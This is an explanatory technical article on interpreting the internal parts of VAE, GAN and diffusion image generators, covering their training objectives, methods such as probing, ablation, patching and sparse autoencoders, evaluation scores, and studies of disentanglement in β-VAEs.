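# Interpreting the internal parts of diffusion, GAN and VAE image generators

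## How the three kinds of image generator work and how they are taken apart

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, often together with a text prompt, into a picture. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until the output resembles a large collection of example images, but the finished weights aren't labeled by what they produce, such as trees or shadows. Interpretability research tries to work out which internal parts do what, and whether a part causes the image feature it seems to be associated with. Most of this work studies variational autoencoders (VAEs), which appeared in 2013, generative adversarial networks (GANs), which appeared in 2014, and diffusion models, which displaced both from about 2020.

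A trained network's weights stay the same from picture to picture, but its activations, the numbers its internal layers produce as it runs, change with each input. Researchers mostly examine the activations, and *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) reserves the word "representation" for them.

### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that code. All possible codes together form the latent space. A plain autoencoder makes a poor generator. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) points out that a randomly chosen code often decodes to a meaningless picture, because nothing in the training organizes the space between the codes of the training images.

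*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the paper that introduced the VAE, offered a remedy: make the code random during training. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate, and the code is a draw $z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ comes from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Training minimises

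$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The left-hand term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image badly. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for this image, $q(z|x)$, is from the standard Gaussian. Each coordinate contributes $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1)$, which is zero exactly when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. If training drove the KL term to zero for every image, every image would get the same distribution and the code would carry no information, a failure known as posterior collapse. Researchers who want each coordinate to control only one factor of the image, a property called disentanglement, usually change the weight or form of this term.

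After training, a VAE needs only its decoder to generate an image. It draws a code from the Gaussian and runs the decoder once. The images tend to be blurry because, with the usual Gaussian decoder, maximising $\log p(x|z)$ amounts to minimising the squared error between the image and its reconstruction. If the code doesn't determine exactly where a strand of hair lies, the output with the lowest expected error is an average over the possible positions, which blurs the strand.

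### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN has no encoder and never reconstructs anything. In the design of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, a generator $G$ turns a random latent code into an image, while a discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. The two networks train against each other:

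$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

In each round, the discriminator takes one or more training steps on a mix of real and generated images, and then the generator takes a step that raises the discriminator's output on generated images. The generator never receives the training images and learns about them only through the discriminator's gradients. In theory, the game has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and $D$ equals ½ everywhere. In practice, training is unstable, and a common failure is that the generator maps many different codes to the same picture.

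The discriminator can be discarded after training. The remaining generator resembles a VAE decoder in that it turns a code into an image in a single pass. Most later GANs contain convolutional layers, each of which outputs a stack of channels. Each channel, also called a unit, is a small map of values over the image area.

In VAEs and GANs, unlike in diffusion models, one compact list of numbers (a point in the latent space) determines the whole picture, apart from noise that some designs add along the way. A researcher who understands the latent space therefore understands much of the generator.

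### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this could yield high-quality images. Their training procedure takes a real image $x_0$, picks a random step number $t$ between 1 and $T$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape as the image, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

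The constants $\bar\alpha_t$ fall from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues set $T=1000$. With the constants they chose, the image enters the mixture at step 500 with weight 0.28 and the noise with weight 0.96, and by step 1000 the weight of the image has dropped below 0.01. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

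$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\big].$$

Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the same network again and again. Each denoising step subtracts a part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, in the original sampler, adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t\eta, \qquad b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

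Here $\alpha_t$ is the share of the signal's variance that survives noising step $t$ alone ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these shares up to $t$), $\eta$ is new Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. Solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives an estimate of the clean image at any step, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. Researchers can use this estimate to see what image a run is heading towards long before the run ends.

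Many newer models use a variant called rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon - x_0$. A straight path needs fewer steps to follow. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 training formulations and found that plain rectified flow ranked behind an ordinary noise-predicting diffusion model. Rectified flow ranked first only when training was concentrated on the middle of the path, where the prediction is hardest. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a study of such models, calls them diffusion models for convenience, as does most of the interpretability literature.

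### From a prompt to a picture

Running the denoiser on pixels takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder to compress images, then trained the diffusion model on the compressed versions (*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*). Stable Diffusion, the most studied family of text-to-image models, uses this method.

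A text encoder, itself a neural network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector for each. Separately, the program draws a random latent, a grid of 32×32 positions with four numbers at each. The latent has 4,096 numbers, while the finished picture has 196,608 colour values. This latent is a small noisy image, unlike the latent code of a GAN, and its top-left corner becomes the top-left corner of the picture.

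Then the denoising steps begin, and there may be anything from about 25 to 1,000 of them. In each step the denoiser usually runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big).$$

This is classifier-free guidance, introduced by Ho and Salimans (2022) in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The difference in brackets is what the prompt $c$ contributes, and a scale $s$ above 1 exaggerates it. (They write the same formula with $w = s-1$.) They randomly dropped the condition from some training examples so that one network learned to make both the conditional and the empty-prompt predictions. Raising $s$ improves individual images but reduces variety.

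With guidance, the effect of switching off part of the denoiser depends on whether a researcher does so in one pass or both. Suppose switching it off shifts the denoiser's prediction by $\delta$. If she does this only in the pass with the prompt, the guided prediction shifts by $s\delta$. If she does it in both passes and each prediction shifts by $\delta$, the guided prediction shifts by $s\delta + (1-s)\delta = \delta$. With $s=5$, the first shift is five times the second.

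After the last step, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass. People call this component the VAE, though Rombach and colleagues trained it with a perceptual loss, a GAN-style discriminator and only a slight KL penalty, which together avoid the blur of the classic VAE. Schaerf compares its job to decompressing a JPEG. The denoiser determines what the image depicts before the decoder runs, and most studies of the internal parts of diffusion models focus on the denoiser.

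### Inside the denoiser

Until about 2022, the denoiser was almost always a U-Net. This convolutional network shrinks the latent in stages to a narrow middle, the bottleneck, and then expands it to its original size. Skip connections carry activations from each shrinking stage to the expanding stage of the same size, which preserves fine detail. The activations at the bottleneck form the h-space, though some researchers also use that name for other layers of the U-Net. They are attractive to study because they are the most compressed activations in the network. Unlike a GAN's latent code, they form a grid of vectors and change at every denoising step, and information can bypass them through the skip connections.

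The prompt enters the U-Net by cross-attention. At certain layers each position in the image produces a query vector, and each prompt token supplies a key vector and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

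For each image position, the model takes the dot product of the position's query with every key and divides by $\sqrt d$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the value vectors. If the only tokens are "dog", with a score of 2, and "tree", with a score of 0, the position receives 88% of the value of "dog" and 12% of the value of "tree". The weights for one token across all positions form a map of the image area. In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the image, and positions exchange information with one another.

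Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and called the result a diffusion transformer (DiT). Their DiT cuts the 32×32 latent into patches of 2×2 positions and turns each patch into a token, which gives 256 tokens. In the largest model, each token is a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes through 28 identical blocks. Every block adds its output to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. The resolution stays the same throughout, so there is no bottleneck. This DiT takes a class label such as "malamute" and no text. The label and the step number set a scale and a shift that every block applies to all tokens alike. When the label was fed in as an extra token instead, the error measure (FID, defined below) was nearly twice as high after 400,000 training steps.

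*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes two ways to add text input to the DiT. PixArt-α adds cross-attention. The MM-DiT, a multimodal version that Esser and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 3, places text tokens and image tokens in one sequence. Each block has separate weights for text and image, and the two sets of tokens exchange information only in the attention operation. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt vectors, whereas an MM-DiT changes them from block to block. Finding where the word *dog* acts in an MM-DiT therefore requires examining the text tokens too.

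Diffusion models now largely use transformers. *DiTailed* (2026) traces recent large image and video models to DiTs, MM-DiTs and rectified flow. Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as central to the current state of the art, and lists DiTs, their multimodal variants and U-Nets among the architectures in practical use. Such accounts are based mostly on models whose makers publish the design.

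To study the inside of a generator, a researcher has to run the network on her own machine, stop it between layers, and read or overwrite the activations. This requires the model's weights as well as a description of it. With a closed service such as DALL-E 3, she can only change the prompt and look at the resulting image. Researchers therefore mostly study Stable Diffusion and Flux, whose weights anyone can download.

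Interpretability research also lags behind the models. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025) screened 1,489 papers up to March 2025 and kept 81, of which 35 analyse latent spaces and 14 analyse how denoising proceeds. The vast majority of the models in these studies are U-Nets. Much of what is known about diffusion models therefore concerns an architecture that the newest open models no longer use, and each finding has to be tested again on transformers to see whether it holds.

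### Four operations

Nearly every experiment on these networks uses one or more of four operations: reading a property from activations, intervening on a part, finding a direction, and decomposing activations into a dictionary.

To read a layer, the researcher generates many images, stores the layer's activations $a$ for each one, and labels each image, say by whether it contains a tree. She then trains a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest probe computes $w\cdot a + b$ and predicts "tree" when the result is positive. High accuracy on images outside the probe's training set means that the layer carries the information in a form the probe can extract, but it does not show whether later layers use that information.

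To intervene, a researcher changes an activation while the network runs and compares the picture with one generated from the same random numbers without the change. Ablation switches a part off, usually by setting its output to zero. Steering adds to activations or scales them. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Causal tracing is a form of patching in which the researcher corrupts the prompt, then restores some activations from the original run to find which ones bring the lost content back.

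Schaerf reports a patching experiment that generates two images and, at every denoising step, overwrites the activations of one layer in the first run with those from the second. The test is repeated for each layer. Some layers transfer the layout of the image, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail. Nearly all the models tested, including transformers, had layers with these separate roles, but in different places. The most important layers are late in the shrinking half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the expanding half in Kandinsky. These results come from visual inspection, without measured effect sizes. Still, the differences in position are a good reason not to assume that a layer found in one model has a counterpart at the same depth in another.

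A direction is a vector that changes one property of the image when added to a latent code or an activation. One way to find a direction is to average the codes of pictures that have the property, then subtract the average code of pictures that lack it to get $v$. Adding $\lambda v$ to a new code should add the property, more strongly as $\lambda$ grows. Shirvani recounts an early success with DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, whose developers computed $z_{\text{base}} + (z_A - z_B)$ from latent codes and got pictures that matched the arithmetic. GAN training does not explicitly enforce this regularity, so researchers have to check case by case how far it holds.

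Decomposition addresses a different difficulty. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may spread over many units, so going through the units one by one can mislead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

in which the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant vector, and all but a few of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. Each dictionary item, with its strength at each position, is a sparse feature. The hope is that one feature stands for one thing a person could name. *TIDE* (2025) is an example of work that trains such autoencoders on diffusion transformers.

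### A part that goes with trees need not make them

Reading a generator's units and intervening on them can give opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landscape generator makes 100 pictures, 50 of them with trees. Two units, A and B, behave identically, each active in 45 of the 50 pictures with trees and in 5 of the 50 without. A probe on either unit alone predicts trees with 90% accuracy.

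When A is ablated (set to zero) and the random numbers are kept the same, only 8 of the 100 pictures contain trees. When B is ablated instead, 49 still do, but the dark patches on the grass under the trees are gone. Some earlier layer sends a signal to both units; A produces trees and B produces shade. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\text{tree}\mid B\text{ active}) = 0.9$, while $P(\text{tree}\mid do(B=0)) = 0.49$, almost the same as the 0.5 without any intervention. Here *do* marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed.

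Interventions can also mislead. If a third unit had been able to produce trees whenever A was inactive, ablating A would have changed nothing, and A would have seemed to play no part in producing trees. Setting a unit to zero may also put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training. If the whole image falls apart as a result, the loss of the trees is little evidence that the unit controls trees specifically. A careful study therefore checks that the rest of the image survives the ablation, and also tests whether increasing A's activation adds a tree to an image without one.

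### Measures

Three scores recur in this literature. Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions of an image. It divides the number of pixels that lie in both by the number that lie in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a unit is active on 80 pixels, the trees cover 100, and 60 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. In the toy case above, a high IoU with trees would have been correlational evidence, like the probe's accuracy.

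The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It feeds both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the resulting feature vectors for the real ($r$) and the generated ($g$) images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

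A lower FID is better. The score describes a whole set of images and cannot grade a single picture. In dissection work, researchers use it mainly to check whether an intervention has damaged overall image quality. The score depends heavily on how it is computed. Peebles and Xie warn that small differences in implementation change it, and the best model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images but 5.24 against the test images. FID values from different papers are best compared only when the set-ups match.

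The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's, which some papers multiply by a constant. A higher CLIP score does not imply a better FID. Among the models that Esser and colleagues trained on ImageNet, plain rectified flow had a CLIP score of 0.247 and an FID of 49.70. A variant that drew its training steps from a different distribution had the best CLIP score in the comparison, 0.256, but its FID worsened to 80.41.

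FID and the CLIP score are also computed with neural networks, so a method can score well by exploiting a network's quirks. Ho and Salimans worried that an older form of guidance, which follows the gradients of an image classifier, might do well on classifier-based measures simply because it works as an attack on classifiers. The same concern applies to any edit that a researcher both tunes and grades with CLIP.

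## The latent code of a variational autoencoder

The most direct way to learn what one coordinate of a VAE's latent code does is to change it. In a latent traversal, a researcher encodes an image, moves one coordinate of its code from, say, −3 to +3 while keeping the others fixed, decodes the code at each step, and compares the resulting images to see what changed. Few codes lie outside this range because training pulls them towards a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

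Much of this work uses dSprites, a set of 737,280 small black-and-white images, each showing one flat shape. Five factors determine every image: shape (three kinds), size (six), rotation (40), and horizontal and vertical position (32 each). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) shows traversals for a coloured version of dSprites. Changing one coordinate moved the shape smoothly up or down and changed nothing else. Other coordinates controlled size, shape, rotation and colour.

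A traversal is an intervention, but the researcher sees only the images she tries, and she has to judge by eye whether one property changed or more than one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train VAEs so that each traversal changes only one property, and for scores that don't rely on visual judgment.

### What a larger β does

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term of the VAE loss by a constant β:

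$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β pulls the codes harder towards a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent.

A toy model shows how reconstruction error depends on β. The data have two independent components, with variances 9 and 2. The encoder and decoder are linear, with one coordinate per component, and the reconstruction term is half the squared error. If a component's variance λ is greater than β, the loss is lowest when the encoder's noise has variance σ² = β/λ, and the component's expected squared error is then β. If λ is β or less, the loss is lowest when the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input. The coordinate then holds pure noise, the decoder ignores it, and the expected squared error is the component's full variance λ.

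At β = 1 both coordinates are active, and the total error is 2. At β = 4 the second coordinate is inactive, and the error is 6. At β = 9 the first is inactive too, so posterior collapse is complete. A larger β therefore worsens reconstruction and removes coordinates, starting with those that contribute least to the picture.

Real VAEs are nonlinear but show the same split into working and idle coordinates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, approximated the KL term with a simpler formula that holds only if every coordinate is either precise or pure noise. On five datasets, the formula and the KL term agreed to within 3% for at least 90% of the training time.

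Gradually raising the code's capacity can soften the trade-off. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* describes a version of the loss that holds the KL term near a target, which starts at zero and rises during training. The model first encodes the factors that matter most for reconstruction, then the others. A model trained this way produced the clean traversals on coloured dSprites and also reconstructed the images well.

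### Which part of the penalty separates the factors

None of this explains why a larger β should give each factor its own coordinate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by splitting the KL term into three. Let $n$ be the index of a training image and $q(z)$ the average of the code distributions of all training images. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|n)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I_q(z;n) + \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

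The mutual information $I_q(z;n)$ measures how much information a code contains about which image it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are statistically independent across the dataset. The sum on the right measures how far the distribution of each coordinate, taken alone, is from the standard Gaussian.

β-VAE multiplies all three by β. That includes the mutual information, which a useful code needs. Chen and colleagues proposed the β-TCVAE, which multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two at weight 1. The total correlation is awkward to compute because $q(z)$ depends on every training image, so they estimate it from each training batch with a weighted formula. FactorVAE, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), adds the same penalty to the ordinary VAE loss.

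The β-VAE's codes became less useful at high β, and the β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off between modelling the data and separating the factors. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference. Of the three terms, the penalty on total correlation therefore seems to contribute most to separating the factors.

That comparison needed a score, and Chen and colleagues supplied the mutual information gap (MIG). It applies to datasets such as dSprites, whose true factors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are known:

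$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $H(v_k)$ is the entropy of factor $k$, and $j(k)$ is the coordinate that carries the most information about that factor. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally likely values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the best coordinate carries 4 bits about it and the second-best carries 1, this factor contributes (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If the top two coordinates carry 2.5 bits each, it contributes 0, even though the code as a whole may determine the position.

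### Two factors turned by 45 degrees

Independent coordinates can still be the wrong ones. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard Gaussians, and let a generator $g$ draw a shape whose size depends on $z_1$ and whose brightness depends on $z_2$. Now turn the code by 45 degrees:

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The pair $(z'_1,z'_2)$ therefore has the same distribution as $(z_1,z_2)$.

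A second generator $g'$ can rotate the code back and then apply $g$. Given random codes, $g$ and $g'$ produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of sample images can show which generator produced them. But traversing either coordinate of $g'$ changes both size and brightness. Raising $z'_1$ by 1 raises both by 0.71 on their scales, and raising $z'_2$ by 1 lowers size and raises brightness by the same amount. Each coordinate of $g'$ carries the same amount of information about size, so its mutual information gap is zero. The total correlation is zero for both generators.

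Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a theorem about any code of two or more coordinates whose density is a product of one-coordinate densities. Infinitely many invertible maps $f$ leave the distribution of such a code unchanged but mix its coordinates completely: $\partial f_i/\partial z_j \neq 0$ almost everywhere, for every $i$ and $j$. The Gaussian case is intuitive because rotating a round cloud doesn't change it, but the theorem also holds for uniform distributions, which have corners that most rotations would move.

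A method that receives only images therefore cannot be guaranteed to recover the factors that generated them. Any success must come from an inductive bias, a preference built into the model or its training that happens to suit the data. The theorem allows such biases, and the VAE has one.

### Why the coordinates tend to line up anyway

Rolínek and colleagues traced that bias to a design choice made for convenience. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, but no covariances between coordinates. Suppose the noise variances of two coordinates are 0.1 and 0.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both variances 0.3 and the covariance 0.2, which this encoder can't represent. If it could represent covariances, the loss would be the same for every rotation of the code.

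Their worked example has two coordinates and three outputs. The decoder maps $(x,y)$ to $(4x+y,\,-3x+y,\,5x-y)$. Noise in the code then causes an expected squared error of

$$50\,\sigma_x^2 + 3\,\sigma_y^2,$$

where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the columns of the decoder matrix. The KL term in effect fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. The best allocation gives the influential coordinate $x$ little noise and lets $y$ be noisy, with $\sigma_x^2/\sigma_y^2 = 3/50$, and the error comes to 24.5 times the fixed product.

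Rotating the code by 45 degrees and adjusting the decoder to match changes the error to $30.5\,\sigma_x^2 + 22.5\,\sigma_y^2$. The two coordinates now matter about equally, so making one of them noisy helps little. The best achievable error is $52.4\,\sigma_x\sigma_y$, more than twice that of the unrotated code, even though the two codes are equally expressive. Training therefore favours coordinates with very unequal effects on the output. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks its axes in the same way, taking the direction of greatest variance first, then the direction of next greatest variance at right angles to it.

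Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version for nonlinear decoders. In a simplified form of the training problem, every minimum has a decoder whose latent coordinates change the image in mutually perpendicular directions. They then tested the explanation by removing the supposed cause, letting the encoder of a β-VAE output covariances. On dSprites, this lowered the disentanglement score (an adapted MIG) from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain VAE scored 0.21, and an ordinary autoencoder without noise scored 0.09. The altered β-VAE's decoder was also nearly as far from perpendicular as a random one. It scored 1.73 on their distance measure, compared with 1.86 for the random decoder and 0.76 for the standard β-VAE.

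This is good evidence for the mechanism, but principal directions need not be the factors a person would name. If two factors alter the pixels equally strongly, every rotation between them gives the same loss, so training favors none of them. Rolínek and colleagues add that nothing in the mechanism directly encourages statistical independence, which is why later methods gained from a separate total-correlation penalty.

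### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained models with six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, at six penalty strengths each, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds on seven datasets. All 12,600 models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent coordinates.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

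A lucky training run is hard to recognise without labels. Locatello and colleagues tried to pick good models using quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and the KL term, and found no clear pattern. They also tried reusing settings chosen on labelled data. These settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and score stayed the same. That fell to 59.3% when the dataset changed, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score changed too.

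The study also found that the penalties made randomly drawn codes less correlated across coordinates. But researchers usually analyse the encoder's mean $\mu$ rather than a random draw, and for most methods the coordinates of $\mu$ became more correlated as the penalty increased. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a classifier learn the factors from fewer examples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, adds that a code can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

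Labels could distinguish the original code from the rotated one, but they are expensive. Locatello and colleagues suggest weaker forms of supervision, such as knowing which images share a factor, or using the order of video frames. Even a little of this helps, as the 45-degree example shows. Two pictures known to have the same size but different brightness differ in one coordinate of the original code and in both coordinates of the rotated code. A training method that requires one coordinate to stay fixed across such pairs can therefore reject the rotated code, which no collection of unpaired images could do.

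Training a β-VAE arguably involved some supervision from the start. Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing β with weakly labelled data or, if none was available, by looking at the latent traversals. A person who keeps the model with the cleanest traversal rows is supplying a preference that the unsupervised objective lacks.

### Interventions on the whole network

Disentanglement scores treat the VAE as a black box. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) instead intervened at four places. They changed one factor of the input image and recorded which latent coordinates responded, swept each coordinate from −3 to +3, as in a traversal, and patched single neurons with activations from another image. They also used mediation analysis to estimate what share of an input change's effect passes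 through a given part of the encoder.

They summarised the results with three metrics. Causal effect strength (CES) is the average squared change in the output when coordinate $i$ takes a fixed value:

$$\mathrm{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|D(z) - D(\tilde z_i)\|^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the decoder and $\tilde z_i$ the altered code. Specificity is $1/(H(p_i)+\varepsilon)$, where $p_i$ describes how the squared change is spread over the pixels, $H$ is entropy and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. It is high when the change stays in one small region. Modularity is 1 minus the average correlation between the activation changes that different factor interventions cause in a layer, so it is high when different factors engage different neurons.

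The experiment consisted of 90 training runs of 30 epochs each, covering six kinds of VAE, five datasets and three seeds. The main comparison is between the plain VAE and a β-VAE with β = 4. DCI in the table is another disentanglement score, based on whether each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. The best possible score is 1.

| Dataset | Factors | CES, VAE → β-VAE | DCI, VAE → β-VAE | MIG, VAE → β-VAE |
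|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 8.23 → 5.02 | 0.100 → 0.305 | 0.005 → 0.118 |
| 3DShapes (rendered objects in a room) | 6 | 22.85 → 18.84 | 0.669 → 0.805 | 0.035 → 0.169 |
| MPI3D (objects, realistic images) | 7 | 4.72 → 2.62 | not computable | 0.085 → 0.049 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 10 | 15.86 → 14.85 | 0.099 → 0.087 | 0.004 → 0.007 |
| SmallNORB (grey toy objects) | 5 | 3.40 → 2.37 | 0.268 → 0.223 | 0.097 → 0.115 |

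CES fell everywhere, as the toy model of β would predict, because noisier coordinates have to matter less. Roy and colleagues see a trade-off in which a VAE loses causal strength as it gains disentanglement. The correlation between CES and DCI was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes, but each value was calculated from at most five architectures. On CelebA and SmallNORB the correlation was positive and not significant. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the trade-off holds on all five datasets.

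A sweep on dSprites gives stronger evidence about the effect of β itself. As β increased from 1 to 16, CES fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1, while DCI rose unevenly from 0.09 to 0.57. But the sweep used a single seed, and at β = 4, DCI varied from 0.16 to 0.47 across seeds.

Roy and colleagues also argue that β-VAE fails when the factors nearly fill the ten coordinates, because it shuts down coordinates the model needs. The MPI3D results fit this explanation, since two of the ten coordinates had a CES below 1. The other results fit less well, since all ten coordinates stayed active on CelebA, and DCI fell on SmallNORB even though it has only five factors. The six architectures also use only five distinct objectives, because the study's β-TCVAE sets all three weights to 1, which makes its objective the same as the plain VAE's. On SmallNORB, the MIG scores of these two models differ by 0.027,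 more than the gain the table shows for β-VAE.

The mediation analysis is harder to accept. For shape on dSprites, it gave values of 0.139 and 0.120 for the first two convolutional layers and 0.001 for the third. Roy and colleagues infer that the early layers handle most factor-specific information. But the layers form a simple chain, so everything that reaches the code passes through the third. Replacing that whole layer and letting the change propagate would reproduce the entire effect, so the low value must result from what the procedure replaced or held fixed.

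Their VQ-VAE had an average CES of only 0.17 on dSprites, although it reconstructed images better than any other model. A VQ-VAE rounds its code to the nearest entry in a learned codebook, here of 512 entries, so small changes to the code were undone and had no effect. A low causal effect can therefore mean that the intervention was undone before it could affect the image.

### Why tables behave differently

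Such findings could reflect properties of VAEs or of the images they are trained on. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained five architectures on four tabular datasets (incomes, credit defaults, bank marketing and wine quality) and on the image dataset dSprites, with three seeds each, for 75 runs.

They first repaired CES. The original sweep from −3 to +3 makes sense for a coordinate that varies over that range. But if a coordinate's standard deviation is 0.1, the sweep goes 30 standard deviations out, far outside the range the decoder was trained on, and for a locally linear decoder it overstates the coordinate's influence tenfold. The new version sweeps three of the coordinate's own standard deviations.

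The β-VAE failed on tabular data. On the income data, its CES was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the plain VAE, and its reconstruction error was about twice as high (0.951 compared with 0.477). Moving any coordinate changed almost nothing, which is effectively posterior collapse. On dSprites, the same β of 4 lowered CES only from 0.168 to 0.133 and barely affected reconstruction.

Roy and colleagues explain this by redundancy, since neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another while the columns of a table mostly don't. The toy model supports this explanation, because it keeps a coordinate only if the variance of the data along that direction exceeds β. Moving a shape changes many pixels together, which adds up to a large variance. The wine table has 11 columns, each scaled to variance 1, so at most two directions in it can have a variance above 4. This argument assumes the toy model's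 scaling of the losses, but it suggests that the collapse occurred because the penalty was too strong for the tabular data. The study tried only one value of β, so it can't show at what value the collapse begins.

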